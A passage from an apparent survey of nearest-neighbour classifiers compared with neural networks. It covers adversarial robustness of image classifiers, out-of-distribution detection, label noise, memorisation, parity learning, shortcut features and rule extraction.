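Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the role of codimension by placing the same two circles in spaces with more and more features. They drew 1,000 random training points from each circle and trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, 20 times for each setting. They attacked the networks with two standard methods that follow the gradient of the loss, one in a single step and the other in 30 small steps. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier classified the same perturbed inputs almost perfectly at every codimension.

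The perturbations also pointed off the manifold, as the theory predicts. In the plane, 88 per cent of them were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11 per cent of random directions. At codimension 500, 93 per cent were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the manifold, but this is weak evidence because nearly all random directions would be too.

The second experiment used two square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 apart, with 450 training examples on a grid. The networks were trained adversarially with perturbations of size 1. Attacks still found adversarial perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbations needed shrank as the codimension rose. Training on 1,682 and then 6,498 examples helped, but even with the largest set the networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples, which made no mistakes. The set-up suited that classifier,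 because if the grids on the two sheets line up, the 1-NN boundary lies exactly halfway between the sheets, which is the best possible place.

A more realistic test used MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit on how much each pixel could change. The nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust than an ordinary network and, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, about as robust as a network adversarially trained with changes of that size. At 0.5, it got 78 per cent of the images right, while the adversarially trained network got none right.

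*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) was an attempt to give networks the same advantage. Its training method searches for the worst perturbation anywhere in an example's Voronoi cell instead of in a ball around the example. This removes the need to choose a size for the ball, and the cells of different classes never overlap. On MNIST, the new network kept 76.3 per cent accuracy at a change of 0.4 per pixel, compared with 2.6 per cent for the earlier adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 there was no overall gain, as the new network did better against large perturbations but worse on unaltered images.

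### Attacks on the nearest-neighbour rule

Most of these comparisons used attacks designed for the network. The nearest-neighbour classifier only had to withstand perturbations meant for another model, which is much easier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also wrote an attack for *k*-NN, which repeatedly finds an image's nearest neighbours and moves the image away from those with the correct label and towards the others. This attack fooled *k*-NN but not the adversarially trained network.

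They point out that the resulting images begin to resemble the digit that *k*-NN takes them for. Most people would call one of them an 8, while the network still called it a 0 with a probability of 0.91. If the change is large enough to alter what the image shows, keeping the old label is arguably the mistake. This defence of *k*-NN works for large perturbations like that one, but the MNIST results don't show how *k*-NN would fare against the best possible small perturbation.

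Another problem remains whichever attack is used. The sampling theorem assumes that the classes never overlap, so each input has one correct label. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved that when an input's label is uncertain, the distance from that input to the nearest point that *k*-NN classifies differently shrinks to zero as the training set grows, for any fixed *k*.

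Suppose inputs in some area are positive with probability 0.9, and *k* is 3. The probability that the three nearest examples to a given spot are all negative is 0.001. As the training set grows, a tiny area around the query can hold more separate spots, each with its own three neighbours. With 3,000 such spots, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one has only negative neighbours, and *k*-NN answers "negative" there. These regions are so small that they barely reduce accuracy, but an attacker needs to find only one of them.

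A larger *k* solves the problem in theory. Wang and colleagues showed that the robustness of *k*-NN approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier if *k* grows in proportion to √(mn log n), where *n* is the number of examples and *m* is the number of features. With a million examples and ten features, and ignoring constants, *k* would be about 12,000, compared with 1,000 if *k* were √n. Nobody had shown whether *k* needs to be that large.

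One practical defence proposed for 1-NN is to prune the training set first. The algorithm keeps examples whose labels agree with a clear majority of their neighbours, and removes others until no two examples with different labels are closer than a chosen distance. On an artificial data set with two features and on measurements of abalones with seven, the pruned version withstood attacks better than ordinary 1-NN at every attack size. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly worse against small perturbations and better against large ones. Pruning seems to help most when there are many examples relative to the number of features.

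The dimension of the data also matters. Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, calculated how far one has to move a stored example towards a query to improve its rank among the neighbours. As a fraction of the original distance, moving up from rank *a* to rank *b* takes roughly

1 − (b/a)^(1/ℓ),

where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Going from rank 100 to rank 10 takes a move of about 37 per cent when ℓ is 5, but only about 7 per cent when ℓ is 30. In features that a network computed from CIFAR and ImageNet pictures, ℓ was often above 30. Furon's formula concerns ranks and not labels, so it overstates the danger where all the close neighbours belong to one class. On the other hand, someone who attacks *k*-NN in a learned feature space can also exploit the network, since a small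 change to an image may cause a large change in its features.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made networks considerably more robust since 2018, but have not solved the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every network with the same strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255, the most robust network listed correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images and 75.3 per cent of attacked ones. The averages over 98 networks are 87.5 and 53.4 per cent. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, 30 networks average 73.1 and 46.7 per cent. The networks date from 2024 or earlier. Their true robustness may be lower than these figures, because other attacks might succeed where these failed.

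The robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rises with the size of the network and the training set but levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some attacked images fool people too. No network in Bunzel's list has come close to that level.

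*k*-NN on raw pixels is not a viable alternative for such photographs, since it misclassified most CIFAR-10 images in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, even without an attack. A classifier's accuracy under attack cannot be higher than its accuracy without one, so good behaviour off the manifold is of little use to *k*-NN on these images. The advantage that nearest neighbours showed in 2018 depended on data that are easy to sample densely.

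Recent measurements support the idea that networks leave many directions unconstrained. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 90 per cent. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network reached that level, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 per cent accuracy and no robustness, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. Real images of a class varied in only about 10 dimensions by the same measure, or 20 by another. Some of the spread comes from the starting noise, but the network still classifies images from almost anywhere in the space with this confidence.

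Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, although even the best networks' sets had a far higher dimension than real images. Salvatore and colleagues propose that the large sets cause the vulnerability by putting every image close to the region of every class. In their simplified model, the typical distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 22 to about 7 as the region's dimension grows. Even 7 is well above 1.7, the greatest length of a perturbation that changes each colour value by up to 8/255, so the model explains the trend better than the size of the effect.

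In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced the same high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, changing the number of pixels but keeping the content much the same. In every kind of network they tried, adversarial perturbations became easier to find as resolution increased. Steering the network towards one particular wrong class took only slightly larger changes than causing any misclassification, and the difference shrank as resolution increased.

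This fits the argument about codimension, but another explanation is that robustness is impossible in high dimensions. Several theorems show that if each class spreads smoothly over a high-dimensional space, almost every input is close to the boundary of any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the theorems do not apply to real image classes, which occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially with resolution. A robust classifier may therefore exist. Whether present networks are vulnerable mainly because of the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is still an open question. Leaving the manifold can't explain every adversarial example, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell mention an earlier experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which some occurred on the manifold itself. That experiment used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and too few training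 examples.

### Confidence far from the data

Networks usually output a probability with each answer, called the confidence. If there are two classes and one output f, the standard conversion gives "positive" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). With more classes, the softmax function gives class *c*, whose score is f_c, the probability e^(f_c) divided by the sum of e^(f_k) over all classes *k*. Confidence therefore depends on how far f is from zero or, with more classes, on how far apart the scores are, and training controls these distances only where there are examples.

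*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100 per cent along almost every straight line that leads away from the origin. A network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. Within that final region, every score is a linear function of the distance travelled. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights there, which ensures that their scores change at different rates along almost every line. The gap between the highest score and the others then increases without limit, which drives the confidence towards 100 per cent.

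The four-point solutions behave as follows. The network is again ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5.

| Input | Network's output | Network's answer | 1-NN's answer | Distance to the closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | negative, 62% | negative | 0 |
| (10, 10) | −18.5 | negative, 99.999999% | negative | 12.7 |
| (−10, −10) | −0.5 | negative, 62% | negative | 14.1 |
| (10, −10) | −0.5 | negative, 62% | positive | 13.5 |

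At (10, 10) the two classifiers give the same label, but the network is far more confident there than at (1, 1), which is one of its own training examples. 1-NN copies the label of (1, 1), the closest example. With one neighbour the vote is always unanimous, so it doesn't indicate that the query is far from the data either. But unlike the network, 1-NN has to compute the distance to the closest example. Here that distance is 12.7, about nine times the largest distance between any two examples.

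The theorem's condition excludes cases like the other two inputs. When x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, both hidden units are off and the output stays at −0.5 however far away the input is. Hein and colleagues consider a constant output like this very unlikely in a normally trained network, but some of the tiny networks that Theiss and colleagues trained levelled off on one side.

The second family of four-point networks, which compares the two features, includes |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5. This output is also −0.5 at (10, 10), and it stays the same all along the diagonal, which is one of the rare lines along which the confidence does not grow. Along the nearby line from (10, 9) to (100, 90), the probability of "positive" rises from 62 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent.

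Pixel values have limits, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the origin. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the result matters for images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images. The CIFAR-10 network also had an average confidence of 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers, none of which belong to its ten classes.

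Dividing the scores by a constant after training does not remove the problem, because the gap between them still grows without limit. Changing the training works better. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the point of highest confidence, and trained the network to give all classes similar probabilities there. Average confidence on the house numbers fell from 80 to 26 per cent, with no increase in error on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76 per cent. The theorem also still applies, so multiplying an input by a large enough factor still produces high confidence.

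Another option is to build distance into the network. A radial basis function network computes e^(−γ‖x − a‖²) for each stored example a, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds them up. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. With γ = 1 and weights of +1 and −1 for the four points, the output at (10, 10) is about −10⁻⁷⁰, which means a confidence of 50 per cent.

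### Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance

One can also keep the network for the answer and use distance only to decide whether to trust it. Researchers call inputs from outside the intended range out-of-distribution. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a widely used procedure that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022:

1. Pass the reference examples through the network and store their features.
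2. Scale each list of features to length 1.
3. For each example, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.
4. Choose a threshold that, say, 95 per cent of these distances do not exceed.
5. Flag a new input if its own *k*-th neighbour is farther away than the threshold.

*Catalyst* (2026) describes a version that averages the distances to all *k* neighbours, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the angle between feature lists. That paper also tests the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean, which accounts for how widely the features vary in each direction, and reports the best results with a multi-scale version of this distance. Training the network to pull each class's features towards a single centre, as in neural collapse, made detection worse.

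All these methods can detect only differences that the features preserve. The hidden units of the four-point network map (10, −10) to (0, 0), the same features as the training example (0, 0). The distance in feature space is therefore zero, although the input is 13.5 away from the closest example. The scaling step can also hide differences. The features of (10, 10) are (20, 19), which is 25.5 away from the closest training features, (2, 1). After both are scaled to length 1, the distance is only 0.3, less than the 0.46 between (2, 1) and the features of the positive examples. Distance in the input space would show that both points are far from the training data, but it is a poor measure of similarity for photographs.

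*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) tests a detection score on a simple task. The score uses counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different class. The researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as unfamiliar. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar digit, the unfamiliar digit received the more suspicious score 89 per cent of the time. However, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar digits also accepted 44 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

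In one case the network labelled an 8 as a 3. The closest stored 3s looked rather different from it, and the closest 2 was nearer in the feature space than any stored 3. A person who sees these neighbours has good reason to doubt the label, but could not tell from the distances alone whether the image belongs to a new class or is a rare but valid example of a known one.

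## Exceptions, wrong labels and hidden rules

An input can be hard to classify even when it comes from the same source as the training data. Nearby training examples may be mislabelled, the input may be of a kind that is rare in the training set, or its class may follow a rule that has little to do with similarity. In these cases, it matters a great deal whether the classifier has stored its examples or found a pattern that covers them.

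### Wrong labels

Suppose the true classes are well separated, but someone has flipped 10 per cent of the training labels at random. If the data are dense, a query's nearest neighbours all belong to its true class, and each has a wrong label with probability 0.1. 1-NN copies one label, so it gives the wrong class for 10 per cent of queries. 3-NN is wrong only if at least two of three labels are wrong, which has probability

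3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. With five neighbours the figure is 0.9 per cent. These errors are measured against the true class, whereas Cover and Hart's formula counts errors against equally noisy test labels.

Voting helps only if the wrong labels are scattered. Drory, Avidan and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the labels in MNIST (*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, 2018). When the errors were scattered at random, a convolutional network trained on the data still reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy. When the errors came in clusters, so that whole groups of similar digits had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. An annotator who labels every poodle "cat" produces clustered errors, and *k*-NN can't correct them either, because a poodle's neighbours are other mislabelled poodles. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that *k*-NN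 can learn from noisy labels about as fast as from clean ones, depending on how spread out the wrong labels are.

Drory and colleagues also found that a network's output probabilities resemble the shares of labels among nearby training examples. If 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels are redrawn at random from the ten classes, 73 per cent of the labels around a typical image are correct, and the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.73. The network therefore outputs the most common label nearby, as *k*-NN does.

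This changes if the network is large enough, and trained for long enough, to fit the wrong labels too. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and relabelled 30 per cent of the cats as objects, or 3 per cent of all the images. They trained a network until it made no training errors. It then classified roughly 30 per cent of the test cats as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. The best strategy would have been to classify every cat as an animal, since 70 per cent of the training cats had that label.

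1-NN behaves the same way if a cat's nearest neighbour is usually a cat, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved a general version of this. The network and 1-NN get a similar percentage of cats wrong, but not necessarily the same cats. The effect disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training the network early. It also did not appear in a fully connected network, which could not reliably tell cats from dogs in the first place.

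*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) calls a method tempered if, even with unlimited training examples, label noise keeps its error above the best possible level but does not raise it to that of guessing. *k*-NN with any fixed *k*, including 1-NN, is tempered. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to fit every label were tempered too, and each extra percentage point of wrong labels added about one percentage point of error, as in 1-NN. Networks whose training was stopped early came close to the best possible error as the training set grew, as *k*-NN does when *k* grows with the data.

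Two classifiers can both fit all the wrong labels and still have very different error rates on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, distinguishes the noise a classifier stores from the noise that affects its answers to new inputs. In one test, a feature with eight values determined the class, 16 binary features were irrelevant, and 15 per cent of the labels were wrong on average. After fitting essentially all of 4,096 training labels, 1-NN had an error rate 12.5 percentage points above the lowest possible. The excess was 7.5 points for a network with 512 hidden units and 0.5 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Copying one noisy label accounts for 10 of the 12.5 points for 1-NN. The other 2.5 come from neighbours that match the new input on the irrelevant features but belong to the other class.

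More data did not help the network, whose excess error had been only 5.1 points with 256 examples. But *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for a simple kind of data, the harm to networks with one hidden layer fades as the number of features grows.

Size and depth seem to matter as well. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 60 per cent of its labels flipped was most accurate midway through training, before it had fitted all the training labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled images, plus 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars, but large, deep convolutional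 networks, unlike the ResNet-18, reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted every car.

The outcome was much the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs, so it can't be explained just by cars looking little like cats. Wrong labels can still make a network less accurate than clean labels would, even when it gains nothing from stopping early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced the behaviour mathematically in a kernel machine with a suitable fixed kernel, but they do not know how deep networks come to learn features that have the same effect.

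In the extreme case, every label is random. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks all fitted the training labels almost perfectly and became confident about new images, but they disagreed about which classes those images belonged to. They would have agreed if they had been copying the label of the closest training image by a shared measure of distance, but each network could still have been doing this with its own measure.

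The networks also did not store the examples one by one, as 1-NN does. According to the curve Attri and Guth fitted to their results, a network trained on 3,125 randomly labelled images had to see each image about 59 times to get 95 per cent of the images right, but one trained on 50,000 had to see each image only about 36 times. The same happened with images of random pixels, so the benefit of having more images does not come from shapes or textures they share, and its cause is unknown.

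Training on random labels can even produce useful features. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that Anagnostidis and colleagues call benign memorisation. If the training set also includes altered copies of each image, a network can fit random labels perfectly and still learn features that help *k*-NN classify. Given the true labels, *k*-NN classifies better with these features than with the untrained network's features.

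### Rare cases

A larger vote protects against wrong labels, but it also outvotes rare examples. Suppose a training set contains one ostrich, correctly labelled "bird", and the images most like it all show mammals. If that ostrich is the closest neighbour of a new ostrich, 1-NN labels the new one correctly, but 3-NN labels it "mammal" by two votes to one. Within the training set, the ostrich looks the same as a mislabelled mammal, since each is a single example whose label differs from those of its neighbours.

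Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate classifier therefore has to memorise both. Each class contains a few common kinds and a long tail of rare ones, so some of the *n* training examples will be the only one of their kind. Fitting such an example can improve the answers for its whole kind if that kind makes up about 1/*n* of all inputs, but achieves almost nothing if the kind is far rarer. A learner cannot tell these cases apart from one example. If it ignores all such examples, it also loses the useful ones, and in a long-tailed distribution the lost accuracy adds up.

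Feldman's numerical illustration has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

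The argument holds only if nothing else in the data reveals the label of a rare kind and the label of one example tends to apply to others of its kind. 1-NN meets the second condition if examples of a kind lie close together. Feldman expects deep networks to meet it too, because their last layers have some properties of nearest-neighbour rules. But memorising a wrong label on an example of a common kind is unnecessary and can do harm, because the other examples show what the label should have been.

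Feldman defines the memorisation score of a training example as

P(the classifier gives the example its label, if trained with it) − P(the same, if trained without it).

The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. 1-NN has no random parts, so an example's score is 1 if the closest other example has a different label and 0 if it has the same label (ignoring ties and duplicates). All four points in the plane score 1 because each point's closest neighbours belong to the other class.

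The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured by whether the test example is classified correctly. In 1-NN, for instance, (1, 1) has an influence of 1 on a negative test example at (0.9, 0.8), because deleting (1, 1) turns its whole quadrant positive. The other three points have an influence of 0.

Measuring these memorisation scores directly would mean retraining a network many times without each example, which adds up to millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, 2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on random selections of 70 per cent of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same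 number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6.

They then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs, which included 1,462 different test images. Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

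In these cases the network behaves much like 1-NN, since one training example strongly affects its answer for a similar input. The two images in most pairs looked alike, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which explained almost all of the overall drop of 2.5 percentage points.

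But 97 per cent of the ImageNet test images had no such partner, whereas in 1-NN each answer comes from a single example. An influence of 0.15 is also fairly weak. The training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points, whereas deleting an example in 1-NN either changes an answer or does not. Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs from the same class, so their figures leave out training images that caused mistakes in other classes.

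An unusual training image changes the distances in a network's feature space, whereas in ordinary *k*-NN the distance stays the same whichever examples one stores. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random selections of the data. Just 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features had already brought the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

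*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. 1-NN copies the label of a single stored example, so it cannot combine information from two.

### Prediction depth

Memorisation scores require thousands of trained networks. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced a measure of how hard an example is that needs only one network. They recorded the training set's activations at a series of layers, including the input, and ran *k*-NN with *k* = 30 on each. An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which onward every *k*-NN answer matches the network's final answer. For example, if the network's final answer is "frog" and *k*-NN on layers 0 to 4 gives "cat", "frog", "cat", "frog" and "frog",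 the prediction depth is 3.

When an input has a small prediction depth, networks tend to learn it earlier in training, place it farther from the decision boundary and classify it more accurately. Networks from different training runs also agree more about it.

An image's depth can depend on whether the network trained on it. Among the birds in CIFAR-10, small garden birds had a low depth either way. Birds in flight against a blue sky had a low depth when they were new to the network, because *k*-NN settled on "aeroplane" almost at once, but a high depth when the network was trained to label them "bird". Ostriches had a high depth when they were new, but a low depth when the network had trained on them, because it could easily group an ostrich labelled "bird" with other birds. Blurred pictures and rare kinds of bird had a high depth in both cases.

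Of the 100 images that most strongly followed the ostrich pattern, the full network classified 25 per cent correctly, while *k*-NN on the fourth layer classified 98 per cent correctly, so later layers had overturned correct answers. This difference is hard to exploit in practice because identifying these images requires knowing how the network treats them when given their labels.

Networks also tend to fit wrong labels in their later layers. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40 per cent of the training labels, *k*-NN on the early layers tended to give the affected images their original class, and only later layers produced the label the network had learned. Over the course of training, too, the original class appeared before the assigned label. This is consistent with Schneider's finding that adding neighbours from a network's feature space helps more when more of the training labels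 are wrong, presumably because mislabelled images still lie near images of their true class.

Prediction depth shows the layer at which an answer becomes visible to *k*-NN, which need not be where the network stores what it has memorised. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had fitted a training set with 10 per cent wrong labels. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, leaving the other layers unchanged. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels almost every time, so the information must have been stored elsewhere. Switching off about five units, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change the answer for a memorised image.

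More recent work combines or replaces these measures. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that shows prediction depth beside the number of an example's nearest neighbours with a different label, so users can compare what is hard for the network with what looks hard in the data. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add random noise to a trained network's activations and measure how much noise is needed before the network gives its original answer in at most half of the trials. Images with high memorisation scores changed class under less noise, and networks trained with more random labels were less stable on average. The method needs only one network, but instability only correlates with memorisation, and an image can also be unstable because it is ambiguous.

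### Parity

Sometimes an exact rule determines the class, but comparing similar examples hides it. The four points in the plane are the smallest example of parity, the rule that a string of zeros and ones is positive if it contains an odd number of ones.

There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. Suppose we label each one by whether it has an odd or even number of ones, store 1,023 of them, and use *k*-NN to classify the missing one. Its ten nearest neighbours each differ from it in one bit. Changing one bit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so all ten neighbours have the opposite label. *k*-NN therefore misclassifies whichever string is left out, for any *k* up to ten. If we store a random half of the strings instead, 1-NN is still wrong on about 99.9 per cent of the rest.

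The next 45 strings differ from the query in two bits and have the right label, and the 120 after that have the wrong one. If all the other strings were stored, a vote of between 21 and 89 neighbours would therefore be correct. This works only because of how many strings there are at each distance, and the method offers no way to find such a *k* except trial and error.

A method that looks for the rule needs very little data. Suppose we know that the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the ten bits. Each labelled string then gives an equation with ten unknowns, one per bit, for whether that bit belongs to the subset. Ten independent equations determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, finds it quickly. However, if one of the ten labels is wrong, the solution is a different subset, and its parity mislabels exactly half of all strings.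 In a 1-NN classifier, the same error would affect only strings near the mislabelled one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that learning a parity of a few bits is believed to become inherently slow when even a small share of the labels is wrong.

A ReLU network can compute parity. If s is the number of ones, ten hidden units are enough for ten bits:

f(x) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 9) − 0.5.

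The output zigzags between −0.5 for even s and 0.5 for odd s. With two bits, this is the four-point network.

Such weights are hard to find by training. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a network that computes the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits is no more accurate than one that guesses, and the gradient gives almost no indication that the network is close. Earlier theorems showed that some parity must be hard to learn for any training method of this kind, but not whether a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful about any parity above a minimal size when it is trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations.

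*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for networks of any practical size trained by gradient descent with a little noise, and notes that other methods can learn parities exactly. The obstacle is therefore the training method. A trained network can fail on long parities, as *k*-NN does, even though weights that solve the problem exist.

Networks do better if only a few bits matter. Suppose the label is the parity of three unknown bits out of 50. There are 19,600 possible triples, and 20 correctly labelled random strings are usually enough to identify the right one. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, need on the order of 50³ = 125,000 such averages. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that stochastic gradient descent learns such parities at close to this limit. Networks can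 also learn some other exact rules, such as modular addition.

*k*-NN performs poorly when it compares all 50 bits. With 1,000 random examples stored, the nearest one typically differs from the query in about 14 bits, and 1-NN is right only about 54 per cent of the time. If it compares only the three bits that matter, it needs just eight stored examples, one for each pattern of those bits, to be right every time. A network can learn which features to use, but 1-NN has no way of choosing them.

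### Shortcuts

A network can also learn to rely on the wrong features. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs, 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. The colour of the ground is much simpler to compute than the shape of an animal, and Maini and colleagues list a strong bias towards simple features as one of the main accounts of how networks learn. A network that relies on the ground classifies 950 photographs correctly and can then memorise the other 50.

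*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that this combination is particularly harmful. The network can classify most examples using an irrelevant feature that happens to predict the class, and it memorises the exceptions, so the loss falls to zero before the network has learned anything better. If it could not memorise the 50 exceptions, they would keep producing errors, and gradient descent would keep changing the weights in response. The paper proposes a training method that uses signs of memorisation to reduce the influence of such features. The training loss is near zero whether memorisation is useful, as it can be for an ostrich, or harmful, as it can be for a cow on sand.

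A test set from the same source will not reveal the problem, because the ground also indicates the correct animal in 95 per cent of its photographs. The network fails when this association no longer holds. For example, it gets nearly every photograph wrong if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

*k*-NN doesn't select features in this way. Its distance includes every feature, with weights fixed in advance, so irrelevant features can outweigh the one that matters. Suppose there are five binary features with equal weight, the first determines the class, and the query is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The stored example (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) belongs to the same class and is at squared distance 2. The example (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to the other class and is at squared distance 1, so 1-NN copies the wrong label. Metric learning could correct this by giving the first feature more weight.

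Because every feature counts, a single misleading one has a limited effect if it makes up a small part of the distance. But the ground in a photograph can cover more pixels than the animal, so *k*-NN on raw pixels may also match a cow on sand with camels on sand. *k*-NN on a trained network's features uses any shortcut the network has learned, though the neighbours can help a person notice the problem if a photograph of a cow returns only camels standing on sand.

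## Extracting rules from a trained network

Rewriting a network as a rule that people can read would make its reliance on the colour of the ground easy to see. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One turns each unit into a small rule and chains the rules together. The other ignores the units, uses the network to classify many inputs, and fits a readable model to the results. This model, called a surrogate, stands in for the network.

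### Reading rules from the units

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes networks that contained rules from the start. A program called KBANN translated textbook rules into a network, with one unit for most of the conclusions, large weights for the conditions in a rule and small weights for everything else. Ordinary training then corrected the weights, and the extraction method translated the result back into rules.

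The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on (near 1) or almost fully off (near 0), and that units keep their original meaning during training, so that the new rules can use the old names. A unit is on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Older methods searched for every set of inputs that is enough to exceed it, and the number of sets doubles with each additional input. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules found this way often amounted to "at least M of these N conditions hold". Their method looks for such rules directly:

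1. Sort each unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to repair any damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to "at least M of N".

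In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which is above it. The light inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

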